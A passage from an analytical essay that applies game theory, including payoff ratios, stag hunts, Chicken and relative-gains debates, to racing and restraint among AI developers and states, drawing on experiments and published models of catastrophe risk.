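
The multiplayer experiment paid participants between €10 and €18, and the accountability experiment paid everyone £1 whatever they chose. Even the largest sums in the earlier research, a jackpot of about £100,000 and ultimatum games worth months of wages, didn't put anyone's livelihood at risk as bankruptcy would. Cooperation on game shows stayed flat at high stakes, which is a reason to expect little change at somewhat higher stakes. But we can't extrapolate from it to cases where one outcome would close the company, because behaviour can shift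 abruptly towards or away from cooperation when survival is at stake.

A catastrophe changes the ratios between the payoffs as well as raising the stakes. If mutual defection in the original game causes an accident that costs each company 50, P falls from 200 to 150 and K rises from 0.59 to 0.69. If the accident costs each company 150, P falls to 50, below the 90 that a lone cooperator earns. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to Chicken, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

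*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) compared individuals and groups in two games of Chicken. Groups were no more competitive than individuals when mutual competition had a very low payoff. This suggests that groups can restrain themselves when mutual competition would be bad enough for them, though the losses in the laboratory were tiny.

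How higher stakes affect companies depends largely on who pays for an accident. If it costs the public a billion dollars and the companies nothing, the ratios between the companies' own payoffs stay the same, and a purely profit-seeking company has no more reason to hold back than before.

### Which results to rely on

The direction of K's effect is the safest result to apply to companies. Cooperation is more common when K, the gain from mutual cooperation relative to the range of payoffs, is larger. This holds among individuals and in larger groups, and groups seem to respond to conflict at least as strongly as individuals do. Temptation may well have a larger effect than in the single-game experiments, because managers can compare a new opportunity with the old one.

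The cooperation rates themselves won't transfer. A rate of 50 or 60 percent among pairs of strangers is a poor guide to how often six companies would cooperate when their executives answer to boards. Repeated contact could raise the rate, and extra rivals could lower it. We don't know how these influences combine, since each experiment changed only one or two of them.

It is harder to say whether the moral bargain hunting that Yamagishi and colleagues described carries over to companies. A company could publicly show restraint on a minor product and then compete fiercely on a major one, much as participants gave away ¥300 and kept ¥1,500. But people who do this are thought to be protecting their good opinion of themselves, whereas a company might be protecting its reputation with customers or regulators, who can check what it did when more was at stake.

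## How can the race between AI developers be written in payoff ratios?

Suppose two companies develop the most capable AI models, and each chooses between restraint and racing. Restraint means developing more slowly to leave time to test models and make them safer. Racing means developing as fast as possible.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a similar choice in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their version, a company cooperates by keeping its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

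| Payoff | The company | Its rival | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Races | Holds back | The revenue and the lead that come from being first, minus any harm to its reputation and its share of the cost of an accident |
| R | Holds back | Holds back | Its usual share of the market, safer products and the lowest risk of an accident |
| P | Races | Races | About the same share of the market as under mutual restraint, but less safe products and more risk |
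| S | Holds back | Races | Fewer customers, a rival with a lead, and exposure to accidents that the rival causes, perhaps with a better reputation |

Whether these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma depends on their sizes. If T = 8, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 1.8, in any unit of value to the company, racing gives the company a higher payoff whatever the rival does. K, the gain from mutual restraint as a share of the payoff range, is only 1/6.2, or about 0.16.

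If the market doubles and every payoff doubles with it, K is still 0.16. Now suppose the market stays the same size but the first company to reach some milestone wins an extra prize of 4. A company that races alone always wins it, and two companies that make the same choice each have an even chance. T rises by 4 to 12, R and P rise by 2 to 7 and 6, and S stays at 1.8, so K falls to 0.10. The gain from mutual restraint is still 1, because one company wins the prize whether both race or both hold back, but the temptation to race has grown from 3 to 5.

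The effect of a growing prize depends on how much of it goes to the first company. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first in AI is always a large advantage. Companies that enter later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. The race may also have no finish line, and then being first to one milestone might be worth little by the next.

### Adding a shared catastrophe

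Suppose racing can cause an accident that lowers each company's payoff by 20, with a chance of 10 percent if one company races and 20 percent if both do. The expected loss is 2 when one races and 4 when both do, so T falls from 8 to 6, P from 4 to 0 and S from 1.8 to −0.2. R is still 5.

| Cost of the accident to each company | T | R | P | S | K-index | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
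| 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.81 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 5.5 | 5 | −1 | −0.7 | – | Chicken |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | −4 | −2.2 | – | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At a cost of 20, racing still gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, but the dilemma is much milder. If the companies expect to face the same choice repeatedly, the discount factor they need to sustain restraint falls from 0.75 to 0.17. Between costs of 22 and 30 the game is Chicken, so a company does better to hold back only if its rival races. Above 30, it does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

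The absolute size of the loss matters here because the loss affects the four outcomes unequally. If the same accident had a 10 percent chance of happening whatever the two companies did, perhaps because a third developer was racing anyway, every payoff would fall by 2 and K would stay at 0.16.

The calculation assumes that the company believes the risk is as high as stated and would bear the whole loss. If it thinks the risk is a tenth as high, or expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, the payoffs are 7.8, 5, 3.6 and 1.6, and K is 0.23.

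A larger market can have the same effect as disbelief. If the commercial payoffs grow tenfold but the loss from the accident stays at 20, the total payoffs become 78, 50, 36 and 16, and K is again 0.23. The loss that made restraint attractive is now smaller relative to the commercial payoffs. This is one way higher stakes could make restraint harder, even if the commercial payoffs all grow in proportion.

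K stays the same as the market grows if the accident destroys the company's own business, because the loss then grows with the business. If the chance of losing everything is 10 percent when one company races and 20 percent when both do, the payoffs are 7.2 for racing alone, 5 for each company when both hold back, 3.2 for each when both race, and 1.62 for holding back alone. K is then 0.32 for a market of any size.

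### How bad is it to lose the race?

Many formal models of the race compare three outcomes: winning safely, losing to a rival that wins safely, and a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give these outcomes values of 1, 1 − e and 0. The number e, which they call enmity, is the loss from a rival's success as a share of the loss from a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Enmity can reflect a wish to be ahead as well as material harm.)

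Each team in the model has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its s is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than reducing safety in determining who finishes first.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, since a project succeeds with probability s. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

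s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving e in the two-team race removes the risk altogether. Doubling the number of teams does as much harm as doubling the enmity between them.

Multiplying the values of all three outcomes by 10 does not change e, because e is a ratio. A bigger prize makes the race more dangerous only if it makes losing worse relative to a disaster.

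Knowing more about a rival can also make the race more dangerous. In the first example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know each other's capability, because the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

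A trailing competitor may take more risks than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, one of which starts behind. If the states are highly adversarial and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state is too far behind, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

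Their model also shows that making a technology safer can encourage competitors to use riskier versions of it. Something similar happens in our example with an accident loss of 40. At the original risks of 10 and 20 percent, restraint is best for both companies, so neither races. If safety research halves the risks to 5 and 10 percent, the payoffs become 6, 5, 0 and −0.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two selfish companies race in a single round, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to 10 percent.

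### How much faster does racing go?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes an evolutionary model in which the ratio that matters is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. This ratio is written s, which now stands for a speed and not a safety level. Developers who skip precautions advance s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. The prize for winning a short race is so large that the earnings along the way hardly matter.

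To see why the size of the prize drops out, compare average earnings per step. Two safe developers share the prize after W steps. Call what each earns per step 1 unit. Two unsafe developers share it after W/s steps and keep it with probability 1 − p, so each earns s(1 − p). An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2s(1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing. In the usual notation:

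- T = 2s(1 − p)
- R = 1
- P = s(1 − p)
- S = 0

Mutual safety is better than mutual racing when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But developers in the model copy whoever does well, so safe development spreads only when it does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p to exceed 1 − 1/(3s). If racing is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han, Pereira and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off developing safely but racing takes over.

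The payoffs above divide this zone into two games. Up to a risk of 67 percent, T is larger than R and the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 percent, R is larger than T, so a developer would rather be safe if its rival is safe too. Racing still spreads because a safe developer loses everything when it meets an unsafe one.

In *To regulate or not*, developers' earnings along the way matter more than the final prize if that prize is very distant, and safe development then spreads at lower levels of risk. In some of these long races, taking risks would improve the average outcome. The model therefore gives a reason to ask how soon developers expect to win, as well as how much they expect to win.

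In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) weigh the risk of disaster against growth in profits. In their model, each of two firms can change how fast it advances its capability at any time. A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a proportional rate β when its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research.

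If firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β, which is faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If disasters arrive at a constant rate lower than this extra growth, keeping pace forever isn't an equilibrium. If the rate is higher than (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing alone, racing at all times isn't an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, either can occur, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

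With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Doubling every profit doesn't change them, because the future profit that disaster would destroy also doubles. If β rises to 1.5, the lower limit falls to 0.25. Firms that take more business from each other can therefore sustain restraint at a lower level of risk, because they gain less when they all race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the race comes from the prize and how much from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on others. In the main scenario, three companies race through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

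If we remove the contest for the prize first, more than 90 percent of the gap between those two probabilities closes. But this share depends on which of the two causes we remove first. If we average over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in a version where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't estimates of real companies' motives. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, and assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He then sets the strength of the contest to produce that level of spending. The prize therefore plays a large role partly because he assumes a fast race.

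### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

A company that wants to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races, is in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that competition between states for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, the paper argues, then racing to build it risks war between great powers and loss of control of the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. It attributes the dilemma's payoffs to people who favour racing, and argues that they overestimate the benefits of racing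 and underestimate the risks.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for when the game changes. Let winning be worth W, let doom cost D, and let nothing happen if nobody builds superintelligence. Whoever builds it first causes doom with probability q. Building it alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than mutual restraint when

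q > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include what a company loses when its rival wins, because it applies only to the choice of whether to race against a rival that is holding back.

One reader replied that winning might be as good for a company's leader as doom would be bad, for example if the leader hoped that superintelligence would prevent death from ageing. If W equals D, the threshold is 50 percent. Two people who agree about the risk could therefore disagree about which game the developers are playing.

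The post also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so the risk is the same whether one side builds it or both do. If the rival is racing anyway, holding back doesn't make anyone safer and gives up the chance of winning. The game is therefore a stag hunt instead of one where restraint is always best.

We can check how much this assumption matters by returning to our two companies and an accident that costs each of them 20.

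| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | T | R | P | S | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 6 | 5 | 0 | −0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 0 | −2.2 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 30% | 6 | 5 | −2 | −0.2 | Chicken |

The commercial payoffs and the loss from the accident are the same in all three rows. Only the extra risk from each racer differs, and existing models make different assumptions about it. Every company's research adds to the danger in Gan's model, but only the most advanced company's does in Fudenberg and Koh's. To tell which game AI developers are in, we would need to know whether a second racing company makes a catastrophe much more likely or only changes who might cause it.

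The effect of trust on cooperation depends on the game. Askell and colleagues calculate that a company should cooperate if it is confident enough that its rival will. In the stag hunt above, the required confidence is 2.2/3.2, or 69 percent. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough. In Chicken, a company has more reason to race the more confident it is that its rival will cooperate.

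Companies may also be in different games from each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one with a lead, and measures the harm from losing control of superintelligence as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Both states race when this ratio is low and pause when it is high. At some ratios in between, both would pause if they trusted each other, and at others the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. States also care about survival and military power, so a company might pause at a different ratio.

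Which game two developers are playing can also depend on the decision they face. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Two companies could easily face all three at once. Each might be willing to adopt a safety test if the other did, yet still want to release its next model first.

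If the companies prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, the game is Deadlock (T > P > R > S) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This could describe companies that think the risk is small and that faster progress would benefit them both. Restraint might still be better for the public, but the companies would have no shared interest in agreeing to it.

### An experiment that moved between games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played competing companies. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in that round, and the player who had advanced furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

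The payoffs for a single round form a Deadlock, because two unsafe players each earn 2 and two safe players each earn 1. Including the prize and the risk changes the game. The table compares players who always choose safe with players who always choose unsafe. I calculated the confidence column

 with Askell and colleagues' condition: it gives the lowest chance of a safe rival that makes always choosing safe worthwhile.

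| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Type of game | Confidence needed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | – | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

People chose unsafe development just as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, even though the higher risk should have made safe development far easier to choose. They responded much more to what their opponent had just done. The small difference between the 10 percent group and the others is hard to interpret, because the researchers recruited that group later and more of its members came from South Africa.

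The players' actual choice was less lopsided than the table suggests, because they could mix safe and unsafe rounds. Someone who chose unsafe once against an always-safe opponent would win the race at little risk. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict behaviour from the type of game alone. People in a stag hunt may race because they expect others to, and may not notice that the payoffs now favour restraint.

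### What do we know about developers' real payoffs?

Nobody has measured T, R, P and S for an AI developer. The models above use assumed values, and the numbers in our example are only illustrations.

Roussel and colleagues cite a plan by the Chinese technology company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This large investment is a cost that the company accepts in the hope of a return, and we can't infer from its size how the return would change if a rival held back.

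Revenue has a similar limit, because a company's accounts show only what it earned in the situation that occurred. If all the leading companies are racing, their revenue is some evidence about P and almost none about T, R or S. A company's market value reflects what investors expect across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each one is. It could double because the whole market is growing, because being first has become more valuable, or because investors think this company is more likely to win. Only the second clearly means that temptation has grown relative to the other payoffs.

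According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk of AI takeover at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it isn't zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the other three soon voiced support.

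These statements may be sincere, but they don't show which game the companies are in. In every game in this section, a company does better when its rival holds back, whether or not it does too. So it has a reason to recommend restraint even if it would race once its rival agreed. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

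Companies may be racing without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish companies would also race in Deadlock, and in a stag hunt if they didn't trust each other. Better evidence would come from choices in which a company gives something up, such as delaying a profitable model while a rival goes ahead, or from internal forecasts of what it would earn by launching before or after its rivals. Even such a delay would need careful interpretation, because the company might have feared an accident, a lawsuit or the loss of its staff, and each of those belongs in a different payoff.

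## What if a developer cares about being ahead rather than doing well?

The payoffs in the previous section included only what a company gets for itself. Its leaders may also care how that compares with what a rival gets, either because they want to win or because they fear what the rival would do with a lead. International relations writers call gains measured against a rival's "relative gains". These differ from payoff ratios such as TEMPT and K, which compare only a player's own possible payoffs with one another.

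In the original game (T = 600, R = 500, P = 200, S = 90), a player who exploits a cooperator finishes 510 ahead. If R rises to 590, exploiting a cooperator earns only 10 more than cooperating, and TEMPT falls from 0.17 to 0.02. The exploiter still finishes 510 ahead, so a player who cares only about being ahead would be as eager to defect as before. If S instead falls from 90 to 20, TEMPT stays at 0.17 but the lead grows to 580.

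### Subtracting the rival's payoff

A simple way to include positional gains is to write a player's utility as

own payoff − k × the rival's payoff

This is the earlier model of altruism with the sign reversed. At k = 0 the player cares only about its own payoff, and at k = 1 only about the difference between the two. In terms of the original payoffs, the four outcomes are now worth:

- T − kS for exploiting a cooperator
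- R − kR for mutual cooperation
- P − kP for mutual defection
- S − kT for being exploited

The gain from mutual cooperation shrinks to (1 − k)(R − P), because the rival enjoys it too. The range from best to worst widens to (1 + k)(T − S), because the player now also enjoys the exploited rival's loss and resents the successful exploiter's gain. Dividing one by the other gives

new K = K(1 − k)/(1 + k)

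With k = 0.5, the four values are 555, 250, 100 and −210, and K falls from 0.59 to 0.20. The table also gives the two thresholds for the discount factor in a repeated game, assuming both players have the same k.

| k | K-index | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Even-odds threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
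| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even a mild concern with being ahead makes cooperation noticeably harder. At k = 1, mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing because both leave the players level, so no amount of future interaction can sustain restraint.

Multiplying every payoff by 10 still changes nothing, because the lead grows in proportion to everything else. But some people may care about whether they finish ahead, rather than by how much, and for them higher stakes make restraint easier. Suppose winning adds a fixed 200 to a player's payoff and losing subtracts 200. In the original game, T becomes 800, S becomes −110 and K is 0.33. If the original payoffs are ten times as large, the 200 matters much less, and K rises to 0.55.

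### Would a state turn down a profitable agreement?

Political scientists debated positional gains in the late 1980s and 1990s. Joseph Grieco defended the realist side in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. Grieco concluded that a state will refuse or leave an agreement, even one that brings it large benefits, if it expects its partner to benefit more. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their main aim is to stop others from gaining on them.

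Grieco also proposed a formula in which a state takes its own payoff and subtracts c times the amount by which its partner's is larger. This is the k model on a different scale, with k = c/(1 + c). It divides K by 1 + 2c, so at c = 1 a state's K is a third of what it would be if the state ignored its partner's payoff.

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) showed that the formula doesn't support Grieco's stronger claim. In its example, a state would gain 25 from an agreement and its partner 60. With c = 0.7, the state values the agreement at 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should sign even though the partner gains more than twice as much. It should refuse only if c is above about 0.71. A state with a positional concern therefore demands better terms, but it rejects an unequal agreement only if that concern is strong enough.

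Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what happens without an agreement. A state may hate to see an ally gain far more than it does, but it will still join the alliance if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same could be true of two developers that both expect a disaster if they race.

The word "defensive" also fits the formula poorly, because the formula rewards a state for being ahead as much as it penalises it for being behind. Suppose a player loses half a unit for every unit it trails by but gains nothing extra from leading. In the original game, this changes only S, from 90 to −165. K falls to 0.39 and the even-odds threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.61, but the equilibrium threshold stays at 0.25. If the player also gains half a unit for every unit of its lead, K falls to 0.29 and the equilibrium threshold rises to 0.54. A player who only fears falling behind will therefore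 cooperate with a trusted partner about as readily as before, but one who also enjoys leading will be less willing to, because trust doesn't reduce the appeal of a lead.

### Does it help to have more rivals?

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that positional concerns impede cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less when there are more. For example, suppose two states consider Lieshout's agreement, which gives one 25 and the other 60, while everyone else gains nothing. If the state that gains 25 compares itself with the average of all the others, with k = 1, it falls behind by 35 when there are only two states. With three, the others gain 30 on average, so it falls behind by 5. With four, they gain 20 on average, so it comes out ahead by 5. Refusing would only leave the gains to others who were willing to cooperate.

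But this works because the two partners gain on everyone outside the agreement. If every state joins and all gain 300, nobody gets ahead of the average, and the agreement is worth nothing to a state with k = 1, however many states there are. A pause covering every AI developer would be such an agreement. The argument also depends on each state caring equally about all the others. A state that fears one particular rival is in the two-player case even if there are a hundred other states.

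Mosher (2003) raised a different objection in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that the number of states usually grows because one breaks up. Under those assumptions, positional concerns can still block cooperation in many cases. Comparing percentages instead of amounts can change who appears to be winning. If a company worth 100 gains 10 and a company worth 50 gains 8, the larger one has gained more money but has grown by only 10%, compared with 16% for the smaller one.

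Snidal also concluded that positional concerns matter much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. Whether this is true of AI depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. A stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma when k exceeds

(R − T)/(R − S)

In the previous section's stag hunt between two developers (T = 4, R = 5, P = 0, S = −2.2), the threshold is 1/7.2, or 0.14, so a weak wish to be ahead is enough. In the experimental race with a maximum risk of 90 percent (T = 12.2, R = 59, S = 5.4), the threshold is 0.87, and Snidal's conclusion holds by a wide margin.

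The three main participants later debated one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with an additional proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

### Can the leader use its advantage?

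Robert Powell asked why states would care about a partner's gains. In his view, states want to do well for themselves, and a partner's larger gain matters if the partner can later use it against them. Whether it can depends largely on how much fighting would harm the states involved.

Suppose that in the original game both players care only about their own payoffs, but whoever finishes ahead can later take half a unit from the other for every unit of the lead. If one player exploits the other, the lead is 510, so the exploiter later takes another 255. T becomes 855, S becomes −165 and K falls to 0.29. These are the same values as when the players care about position for its own sake with c = 0.5.

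Now suppose that using the lead lowers the leader's own payoff by 300. Taking 255 is no longer worthwhile, so the leader leaves the other player alone and K returns to 0.59. The players' motives are the same in both cases, and only the size of this loss differs.

Larger stakes can make restraint harder here. If every payoff is ten times as large but the cost of using a lead is still 300, the exploiter can take 2,550 and K drops to 0.30. This happens because the lead is now large enough to use, even though the first-stage payoffs have all grown in proportion.

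Morrow (1997) pointed out in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* that states can respond to a threat by arming. In Lieshout's agreement, if the partner spends a fifth of its 60 on weapons, the other state can match the 12 and still keep 13 of its own 25. Matching would use up the other state's whole gain only if the partner spent more than 42 percent of its 60. This assumes that the other state has time to respond and that a unit of defence can offset a unit of attack.

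In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) expected that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He gave two reasons. With several major powers and shifting alliances, a state could not easily make itself safer by cutting off trade, and economic conflict could make a rival more threatening. The second reason also applies when there are only two powers, but the first is less reassuring if two states lead a technology by a wide margin.

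A sharper criticism is that the debate confuses assumptions with evidence. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that draws on Powell, the two camps assumed different preferences and then argued as if they disagreed about what states do. Like Powell, the essay treats concern about a rival's gains as something to explain, since it varies with how secure a state is. Powell's approach seems the most useful of the three for AI because it directs attention to facts we could in principle check, such as how long a lead lasts and what its owner could do with it. Grieco replied in the 1993 exchange that Powell had missed other reasons for states to be sensitive to a partner's gains, and one of these could be that some people like to win.

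### How many people want to beat the other player?

An ordinary prisoner's dilemma can't show whether a player wants money or wants to win, because a player with either motive will defect. To tell the motives apart, researchers need choices where they lead to different actions.

Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues ran some of the earliest such experiments between 1959 and 1962. In one of their games, a player earned more by cooperating, whatever the opponent did. Participants still often chose not to cooperate, which lowered their own payoff but lowered the opponent's by more.

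David Messick and Charles McClintock developed a more systematic method in the 1960s, using choices between ways of dividing points. For example, a participant might choose between these three:

| Option | Points for oneself | Points for the other person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 550 | 300 | 250 |
| C | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Option A gives the largest total, and B gives the chooser the most. C makes sense only for someone who wants to be further ahead, since it gives the chooser 50 fewer points than B and the other person 200 fewer. In the k model, a player prefers C when k is above 0.25.

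Psychologists have since used similar choices to sort people into cooperative, individualistic and competitive types. In a 2004 review, Wing Tung Au and Jessica Kwong reported average shares of about 46, 38 and 12 percent. Most people are not competitors in this sense, at least when the sums are small and the other player is a stranger who has done them no harm. But a few competitors can matter a great deal when an agreement needs everyone. If 12 percent of possible players are competitors, the chance of getting at least one is 23 percent in a random pair and 54 percent in a random group of six. Leaders of AI companies are not a random sample, though, and people who enjoy winning may be more likely to reach such positions.

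The motive also depends on whom people compare themselves with. In *Cooperation and Competitive Goals*, a 1974 experiment, people classed as competitive or individualistic played 50 rounds with a partner who cooperated conditionally. Some also saw a made-up average score, chosen to make mutual competition look bad and mutual cooperation look good. The idea was that a competitive person might learn to cooperate to beat the average. Two developers that wanted to outdo a third might likewise have a reason to cooperate with each other.

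Concern about other countries' relative gains varies similarly. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that the importance of relative gains depended on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. In a survey experiment in August 2018, during the US-China trade war, Americans considered a proposal to benefit both countries by removing import limits. Their support was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale when they were told that China would gain significantly more. When the other country was unnamed, the drop was only 0.29 points and was not statistically significant at the usual level.

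Other proposals in the same survey would have benefited Americans at the other country's expense. For these, respondents' concern about harming foreigners offset their wish to gain more than them, even when the foreigners were Chinese. The public may therefore want to stay ahead of a rival without wanting to hurt it. The survey is weaker evidence about officials, who have to think about what a rival could do with its gains.

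### When is a lead in AI worth having?

A company that wants a lead only for the profit it brings can behave just like one that wants to win. Suppose customers will spend 10 on AI and all of them choose the best model. A company that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets nothing. If both race or both hold back, each expects 5. T is therefore 10, R and P are both 5, S is 0 and K is 0. Whatever one company gains the other loses, so maximising profit also maximises the lead.

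The risk of a shared accident affects the two motives differently. Suppose an accident would cost each company 20, and its probability is 10 percent if one company races and 20 percent if both do. The payoffs become 8, 5, 1 and −2, and K rises to 0.40 for a company that wants profit. For a company with k = 1, K stays at 0 because equal losses don't change the lead.

The more a developer cares about being ahead, the worse an accident must also be to deter it from racing. In the previous section's example of two developers, restraint was best whatever the rival did if an accident would cause each company a loss of more than 30. With k = 0.5, the loss must exceed 92. At k = 1, no loss is large enough, which is a weakness of the model when the accident could kill everyone. Grieco's states care about their position because they want to survive, so it would make little sense for them to ignore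 a shared risk of extinction.

The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a lead of one unit earns one unit a year, and each unit earned is worth 0.9 times as much as one earned the year before. If rivals halve the lead every year by copying the leader's work, it is worth 1.8 in total. If the lead stays constant, it is worth 10. If AI systems help the leader improve its next models and the lead grows by 10 percent a year, it is worth 100. People who disagree about how easily rivals can catch up will therefore disagree widely about the temptation to race, even if they agree about this year's profits.

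This disagreement recurs throughout the debate about the United States and China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that restricting China's access to chips might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. If he is right, the gap between T and S is very large, and each government has good reason to worry about the other's progress even if it cares only about its own security.

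In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt new methods. On this view, a country whose models are a few months ahead has gained little that it could use against a rival, and Powell's argument implies that the rival should not worry much about the gap.

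Others accept that a lead could be decisive but doubt that racing for it is wise. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if a state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman similarly warn of war between great powers. If either argument is right, the payoff for racing alone is lower, because rivals would respond before the leader could use its advantage.

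Companies and governments may care about being ahead of different rivals. An American developer might regard another American company as an ordinary competitor, with k close to 0, while its government cares a good deal about both companies' position relative to China. The two companies could then easily agree to hold back, yet face pressure from their government to keep racing unless Chinese developers held back too.

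## What would make racing less tempting relative to restraint?

Governments can change the payoffs from racing and restraint, though they can do little about a company's wish to be ahead. Companies can also change these payoffs by making agreements with one another. Any such measure alters the temptation to race (T − R), the loss from holding back alone (P − S) or the gain from mutual restraint (R − P), and often two of them at once.

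Two companies play the harsher of the repeated games discussed earlier, with T = 800, R = 500, P = 400 and S = 180. The table shows the effect of a measure that moves one payoff by 50.

| Measure | Differences it improves | K-index | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Even-odds threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
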